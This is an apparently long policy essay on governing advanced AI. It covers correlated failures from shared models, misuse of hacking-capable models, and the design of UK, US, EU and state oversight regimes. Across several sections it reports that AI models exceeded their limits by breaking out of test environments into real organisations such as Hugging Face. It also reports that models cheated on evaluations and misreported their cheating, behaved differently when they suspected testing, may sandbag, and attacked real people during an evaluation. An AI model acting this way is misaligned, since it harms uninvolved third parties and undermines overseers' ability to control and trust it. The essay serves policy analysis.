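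Insurance exclusions affect large and small deployers differently. If a wealthy hospital loses cover for its transcription software, it will have to pay for the software's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to check the notes. A small recruitment platform that loses cover may have almost nothing to lose beyond the business itself, and the people it harms can no longer seek compensation from an insurer. Either deployer may also not know that it has lost cover, in which case the loss will not make it more careful. Rosanes writes that brokers have not yet identified some of the gaps.

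## Risks that no single deployment reveals

Liability, insurance and contracts can push deployers to act only on risks they can notice. Some risks don't show up in a deployer's records until the harm is done. For example, many deployers may depend on one model and fail together, an attacker may use a model against an organisation that has never used it, and a model may do damage while its developer is still testing it.

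### A thousand hospitals and one model

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI triage tool that breaks down in one year out of a hundred. If the tools are unrelated, the breakdowns are independent. If every tool runs on the same model and the fault lies in that model, all 1,000 break down in the same year. In both cases, on average, there are ten breakdowns a year and each hospital goes 99 years in every hundred without one.

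The difference matters if simultaneous breakdowns do more harm than scattered ones. When one hospital cannot sort its patients, ambulances can go to its neighbours, but when every hospital is in trouble they have nowhere to go. Suppose, then, that harm grows with the square of *N*, the number of hospitals that break down in the same year. For independent breakdowns, the average of *N*² is the square of the average plus the variance:

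10² + 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 110.

With a shared model, *N* is 1,000 in one year out of a hundred and zero in the others:

0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000.

The expected harm is about 90 times as great, and no hospital can tell from its own experience which case it is in. Real cases fall somewhere between the two. If ρ is the correlation between the breakdowns of any two hospitals, the expected harm is about

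110 + 9,890ρ,

so a correlation of only 0.1 makes it ten times as great as it would be with independent breakdowns.

The result depends on the assumption about the square, because if harm simply added up, both cases would produce ten units a year. The argument therefore applies mainly to services that stand in for one another in an emergency, such as hospitals, banks and power companies.

A public body that collected the records of all 1,000 hospitals could learn more than any one of them, but it could also misread the records. If each hospital's tool had a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year and the breakdowns were independent, a year without any would occur about once in 23,000 years. If the tools shared a model and broke down together, 99 years in 100 would have no breakdowns. A body that knew the 1% rate could therefore infer from a single quiet year that the tools probably share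 a weakness. A body that did not know the rate could mistake the quiet year for evidence of an excellent tool. To tell the difference, it would have to test the model, or at least know which hospitals depend on it. New York City does not yet have a complete list of the AI in its own agencies.

Shared models can do harm even when nothing breaks down. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this mathematically in 2021 and called the problem algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

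Suppose two employers each have one post to fill, and one outstanding person applies to both. The employers choose in random order. Human recruiters recognise her 70% of the time, and the two employers' recruiters make mistakes independently. A screening model recognises her 85% of the time, but when it misses her, it misses her for every employer that uses it.

| Who screens the applicants | Employer A's chance of hiring her | Employer B's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them hires her |
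|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at both | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| The model at A, recruiters at B | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| The same model at both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each of the two employers does better with the model whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They then hire the applicant less often than when both relied on people, even though the model is more accurate. The applicant is also worse off. If she applied to ten such employers, the chance that all ten would reject her would be about six in a million with independent recruiters, but 15% with a shared model. No employer would notice, because she would be one rejected applicant among many.

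*Monoculture Robust Learning* also reviews later research that complicates this. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found evidence that the same exclusion can occur when organisations use different products built on one model, or models trained on the same data. Peng and Garg found that monoculture can help applicants identify employers who would take them, but makes outcomes more of a gamble for people at high risk of rejection. Other work shows that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual people, so an employer could diversify without losing accuracy. If employer B switched to an equally accurate model that made independent mistakes, its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant would rise from 42.5% to about 49%. But B would have to know which model A used and find one whose mistakes were independent of that model's.

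Researchers have begun to measure how independent models' mistakes are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the original worry as errors that become perfectly correlated when institutions share a model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model answered 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.68. It was 0.59 for Llama models and 0.83 for Mistral models. The number of independent forecasters that *n* such agents are worth is

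*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 1.4 for ten agents, and would be only about 1.5 for a thousand. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. That gap is within the margin of error, but the other nine agents added no measurable accuracy.

If hospital breakdowns were as strongly correlated as these forecasts, the expected harm in the first example would be about 6,800 units. This estimate may not hold, though, because wrong forecasts are common and breakdowns are rare.

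Using different models helps less if those models tend to make the same mistakes. Many studies report that they do, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the estimated overlap can nearly disappear depending on how the analyst defines independence and chooses models and questions. For example, most models will miss hard questions, just as students at different schools would. If all the hospitals' tools fail on the same night, the cause makes little difference to the harm, but it does affect the remedy. Buying from several suppliers helps if the fault lies in a shared model, but not if every tool struggles with the same unusual patients.

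### When the attacker chooses the context

A deployer's knowledge of its own work does little to protect it from an attacker, who chooses the task, the target and the moment. The main public argument about misuse in 2026 concerned Claude Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic announced that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits.

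Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) took that view in its headline, but one of its sources said that the model could find more flaws than earlier ones with a weaker prompt, which lowers the barrier to entry. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) emphasised that such models depend heavily on the people directing them, and reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos.

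*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and separates two skills, finding a flaw and turning a known flaw into a working attack. To measure the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's standard GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview or used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum.

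The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But the organisations in Project Glasswing had also begun spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

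*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

A company can search its own software with a model that finds flaws, but a model that writes attacks is dangerous mainly to organisations that have not yet fixed a flaw. Suppose a hospital installs security fixes within 14 days of an announcement. If attackers need three weeks to write a working attack, the hospital installs the fix in time, but if a new model lets them do it in two days, the hospital is exposed for up to 12 days after each announcement. The hospital has changed nothing and could not see the new risk in its own records. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

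In April, only people who could test the model or compare it with others on the same tests could judge how much the danger had changed, and the decision to hold the model back was Anthropic's alone.

### Models that did damage during testing

During a July test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to try to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

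Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into other outside accounts and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In May an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, because it sometimes rewarded models after they got round an obstacle by unintended means.

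After the incident, OpenAI withdrew its research prototype and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess what the models had done. It also delayed the release of its Astra model. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks, though so far it had only asked them for information.

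OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. A contractor had built the tests, and a set-up mistake gave the models internet access without either company realising it. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first signs. It was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

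In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but in September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Its checks before release had not revealed problems this severe. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

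A government tester, the AI Security Institute, had a similar incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A central body that tests dangerous abilities therefore takes on some of the same risks as a developer.

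Commentators disagreed about how to describe these events. Booth reports that observers regard the Hugging Face intrusion as the first real case of losing control of an AI, though its immediate consequences were limited. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward's view that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what it was asked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Whichever description is right, the models harmed a company that had no part in the test.

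The evidence about the models' behaviour was in the developers' own logs. OpenAI's staff saw some of it and let the test continue, and Anthropic did not look until a competitor disclosed an incident. Customers could not see any of it. The January incident may have mattered to one customer, PocketOS, because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the coding agent that deleted the company's database in April. Anthropic has not yet studied the January incident in depth, so the two may have little in common, but in April neither Anthropic nor PocketOS knew there was an earlier case to compare.

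### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how serious various AI risks are and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

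The experts gave the highest responsibility scores to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for both groups was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Deployers received moderate to high ratings. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. The experts also considered users of AI highly vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable.

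Saeri and colleagues infer that for the most severe harms, action by deployers or users "would come too late or operate at too small a scale". They still want deployers to provide additional layers of defence. They also worry that developers and governments may fail together, because competition gives developers an incentive to neglect precautions and press governments for weaker rules.

The ratings are less informative about the experts' reasons. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and who contributes to the harm. A high rating for developers could reflect any of these, and an expert who thinks developers cause a problem may not think they are best at solving it. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a disagreement about values, which better data would not settle. The survey also did not cover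 which measures would work.

The risk estimates are even harder to interpret. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, since they did not ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably linked. Still, the figures are high enough to suggest that some experts were overestimating, or that they had very different events in mind.

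Other features of the survey may have raised the estimates. Some participants nominated themselves, and people worried about AI are more likely to do that. Earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme events much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey ended before the incidents of 2026, so they did not influence its results.

### If AI is a normal technology

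Narayanan and Kapoor give the most thorough reply to arguments for controlling AI at the level of models in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). The essay argues that organisations will give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system that misreads its instructions would fail those earlier trials. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI may matter as much as electricity did. But he expects its effects to take decades, because so much has to go right before an organisation can get real value from a new ability.

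Generative AI has spread quickly in American hospitals, but mostly for drafting notes, the kind of limited work the essay expects to come first. Slow adoption protects less against the other two dangers. An attacker does not have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, and OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face when nobody had adopted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. They add that AI helps defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. If developers made their models useless for this work, defenders would lose a tool that determined attackers could build for themselves.

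The Hugging Face intrusion supports much of this argument. The company's own security systems, assisted by AI tools, detected and contained the attack. The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in ‘Unprecedented’ Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing* reports that safeguards then prevented American models from analysing the credentials of an active attacker, so Hugging Face used a free Chinese model instead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the Trump administration had required these safeguards as a condition of releasing the American models. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

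But Hugging Face is a technology company with specialist security staff. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, although Claude had used only basic methods against them. A small clinic is probably more like them than like Hugging Face. Project Glasswing also depended on model-level control. Defenders had a head start with Mythos Preview only because Anthropic did not release it to everyone at once. That head start was probably short, given how close OpenAI's models were.

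Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research might settle the question. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, they say, its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. They also expected agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

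The models that broke into Hugging Face to get test answers resemble that robot, but they were effective enough to get into a real company, and OpenAI let the test continue after the alarm in June. OpenAI shut the prototype down after the intrusion. These events did not come close to a catastrophe, so they do not refute the claim that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, but they weaken the assumption that a company will react at once when a system misbehaves.

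Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that countries have little reason to compete by lowering their safety standards for the use of AI, because accidents mostly harm the country where they happen, as with nuclear power. They exclude cyberattacks from this argument, and it does not cover accidents that take the form of cyberattacks, as the 2026 incidents did. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' breaches affected organisations in the EU.

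Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with unexpected developments. They reject attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to defend themselves. The example of the 1,000 hospitals strengthens their case, because if rules left only two or three companies able to offer advanced models, more hospitals would depend on each company and more would fail together. Oversight across sectors is still necessary alongside resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers, and they expect AI to cause systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination, that go beyond the immediate effects of any one system.

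Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic likewise believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider the control of AI agents a solved problem, and they expect it to keep pace with the agents' abilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They want research into better controls, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes within companies so that staff use them.

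They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they govern themselves. Unlike defences at the point of use, these proposals place duties on the developer, and they resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the conduct of the largest developers. Liability alone would not be enough, because even a rich developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Someone outside the company needs to check that it meets the standards, because OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alarm in June and let the test continue.

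## What a general body can see and do

A general governing body could do that checking. It would have to decide which companies or models to oversee, get access to them, test them, find out when something goes wrong, and be able to make a company change what it is doing. The UK, the United States and the EU have each set up some of these functions but not all of them.

### Deciding whom to cover

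The EU, California and New York all start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the hiring experiment, has about 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

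6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and a regulator can check that figure without understanding what the model can do. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have built models that do better when they spend more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations excludes. A law also has to specify which training operations count, since a developer may restart a failed training run or use one model to write training data for another. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

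A law's duties could instead apply once a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-protected network. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to test for such abilities, because finding one would trigger the law. Dangerous abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Their own proposal would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as a whole because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A rule for companies also avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one. The company could report regularly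 on any dangerous ability it had found in any of its systems.

The choice of threshold decides which cases the body can look into at all:

| Would the rule reach it? | Training compute above 10²⁶ | Dangerous hacking ability | Developer spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-mini | Almost certainly not | Depends on the test | Yes |
| A prototype that OpenAI uses only internally | If it is large enough | If OpenAI lets someone test it | Yes |
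| Llama-3.1-8B in a hiring filter | No | No | Meta, but not the employer |
| A small company's cheap model that hacks well | No | If someone tests it | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a company might split itself up to stay below the spending threshold, but they argue that courts already handle this in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that it would be obvious. They have no good answer for the small company with a dangerous model. If such models spread, they write, governments could limit who may possess them, which would seriously restrict personal liberty, or spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

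### The UK and the United States

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research organisation within a government department. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 advanced systems. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that developers let the institute test models before release under voluntary agreements. The institute cannot demand access to a model, stop a release or fine anybody.

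Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Polo added that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. In December, the Prime Minister called for developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

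The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with all five major American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, covering hacking, biology and chemical weapons. No statute establishes CAISI, so a later administration could close it.

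President Trump added a second scheme on 2 June 2026 with the executive order published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works as follows:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
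4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step by the developer is voluntary, and by its own terms the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet it.

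The administration had other ways to apply pressure. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in June the US temporarily restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in effect banning foreign users from both. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. American oversight is therefore stronger in practice than on paper, so it is hard for a company to know in advance what the government will require.

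### The EU and the American states

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models the information they need. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than a set amount of compute is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

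These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first test of these powers may be the proceedings that the Commission reportedly plans against Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents. The case is difficult because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. That exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased prototype better than it fits a model that a company tests again after putting it on sale.

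California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, an area where the EU's exemption is unclear. The law protects employees who report dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this approach, in which compute triggers rules about a company's general conduct, as a sensible intermediate step.

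New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator.

| | Testing before release | Reports of incidents | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No duty yet | None |
| US executive order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No duty | None in the order |
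| European Commission | By the provider; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Restriction, withdrawal, fines up to 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | By the developer, which publishes a summary | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | By the developer, under its published framework | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

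For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, so the state relies mainly on publicity to change the company's behaviour.

### What central testers have found

The UK institute's tests of hacking ability show what a body outside any deployment can learn. The institute uses two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The model has to carry out a whole chain of steps by itself. Until May 2026, no model had completed Cooling Tower.

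That month, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. It outperformed both the earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. One success would have been enough to answer the institute's question, though, because an attacker can try again. Ten failures would have been less conclusive, because a model that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts will fail all ten in about one in nine such tests.

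The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete without human direction. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By May 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 were ahead of that trend. Over a year, the tasks become almost three times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster one. The institute could not tell whether the two models marked a lasting acceleration or were exceptions.

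These figures probably understate what the models can do. To keep results comparable, the institute limited each task to 2.5 million tokens. It has used up to 100 million in other experiments, and recent models gain most from a higher limit. However, an attack on a simulated network does not show how often a model would succeed against a company whose staff notice and respond.

A hospital could not have produced any of these results from its own use of AI, but they affect how quickly it must install security fixes.

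Central testers have also learned how models behave under pressure to succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK institute ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. More capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute attributed the differences between models to how developers had trained them. A buyer therefore cannot infer a model's honesty from its test scores.

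The AI Security Institute also asked the models whether they had cheated. The models both admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. A company that supervises its coding agent by asking what it did would often get a misleading answer. The institute describes its counts as lower bounds because the program that monitored the runs may have missed some cases.

The institute has also found some improvement. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. This is one reason developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google,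 Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports. Testers who met only refusals would learn little about what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

### Small models and models that recognise tests

A body that concentrates on the largest models will miss harm from small ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which showed a racial gap in the hiring experiment, falls far below every compute threshold.

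Supporters of thresholds can reply that they never meant thresholds to catch biased hiring, which other rules cover, such as the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. Extending a general body's remit to every sensitive use also has drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, credit or health care. They argue that because the bill counted minor decisions leading up to the final one, a small business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

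Central tests of large models face a different problem, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of cases where it suspects a test and in 5% of all other cases, including real use. If it suspects 10% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 4.6%. If it suspects 96% of them, they will measure about 1.2%, roughly a quarter of the real rate.

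Testers need to know how much suspicion of a test changes the model's behavior, because the 96% would be harmless if it changed nothing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

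Models might also hide what they can do. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* notes that Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but it does not want to rely on tests alone.

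The UK institute had an accident of its own in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, during a hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through something they already trust, on real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In this case, believing it was in a test made the model more dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated.

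That advice makes only the bad test results usable. If Mythos 5.2 behaves well in a test it recognises as a test, a central body learns little about how it will behave in a hospital or a software company. Reports from those places could help fill the gap if somebody collects them.

### Refusals and slow rules

A tester that relies on voluntary access can lose it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the company said the model was available only to certain American organisations.

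Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came as Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

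The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, defended the voluntary approach in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and argued that its trusted relationships gave it access to models representing the industry's main advances. The argument has some merit, because a body that misses one model in a series can still follow the trend, but the institute cannot tell whether a model it missed was dangerous.

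A British law requiring access would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. A compulsory scheme would also subject developers to conflicting demands if the US government asked them to withhold a model that the UK government required them to share.

Legislation also moves more slowly than the models it covers. A law might easily take two years to draft, pass and bring into force. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in that time. Legal definitions can quickly look out of date, as in SB 53, which requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. That clause would not cover the intrusion in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because nobody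 was injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it is unclear whether the intrusion meets that test.

The best reply is to put few technical details in the law itself. The executive order leaves its threshold to the National Security Agency, which can revise it without the President. The UK institute revised its estimate of the doubling time within about six months. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models, so a threshold based on a company's spending would need fewer revisions than one based on compute. But an agency that can change the rules quickly is also easier for companies and politicians to influence.

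### Who influences the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. A body that tests AI is vulnerable because it needs AI companies for access, knowledge and often staff. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that CAISI has fewer staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. A tester in that position has to accept much of what a developer says about its own model. If access is also voluntary, a developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model.

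Hiring people who understand the models does not remove the conflict. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares to become director of CAISI and was pushed out after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. An agency that excludes developers' former employees avoids one source of bias but loses many of the people best able to find a model's faults.

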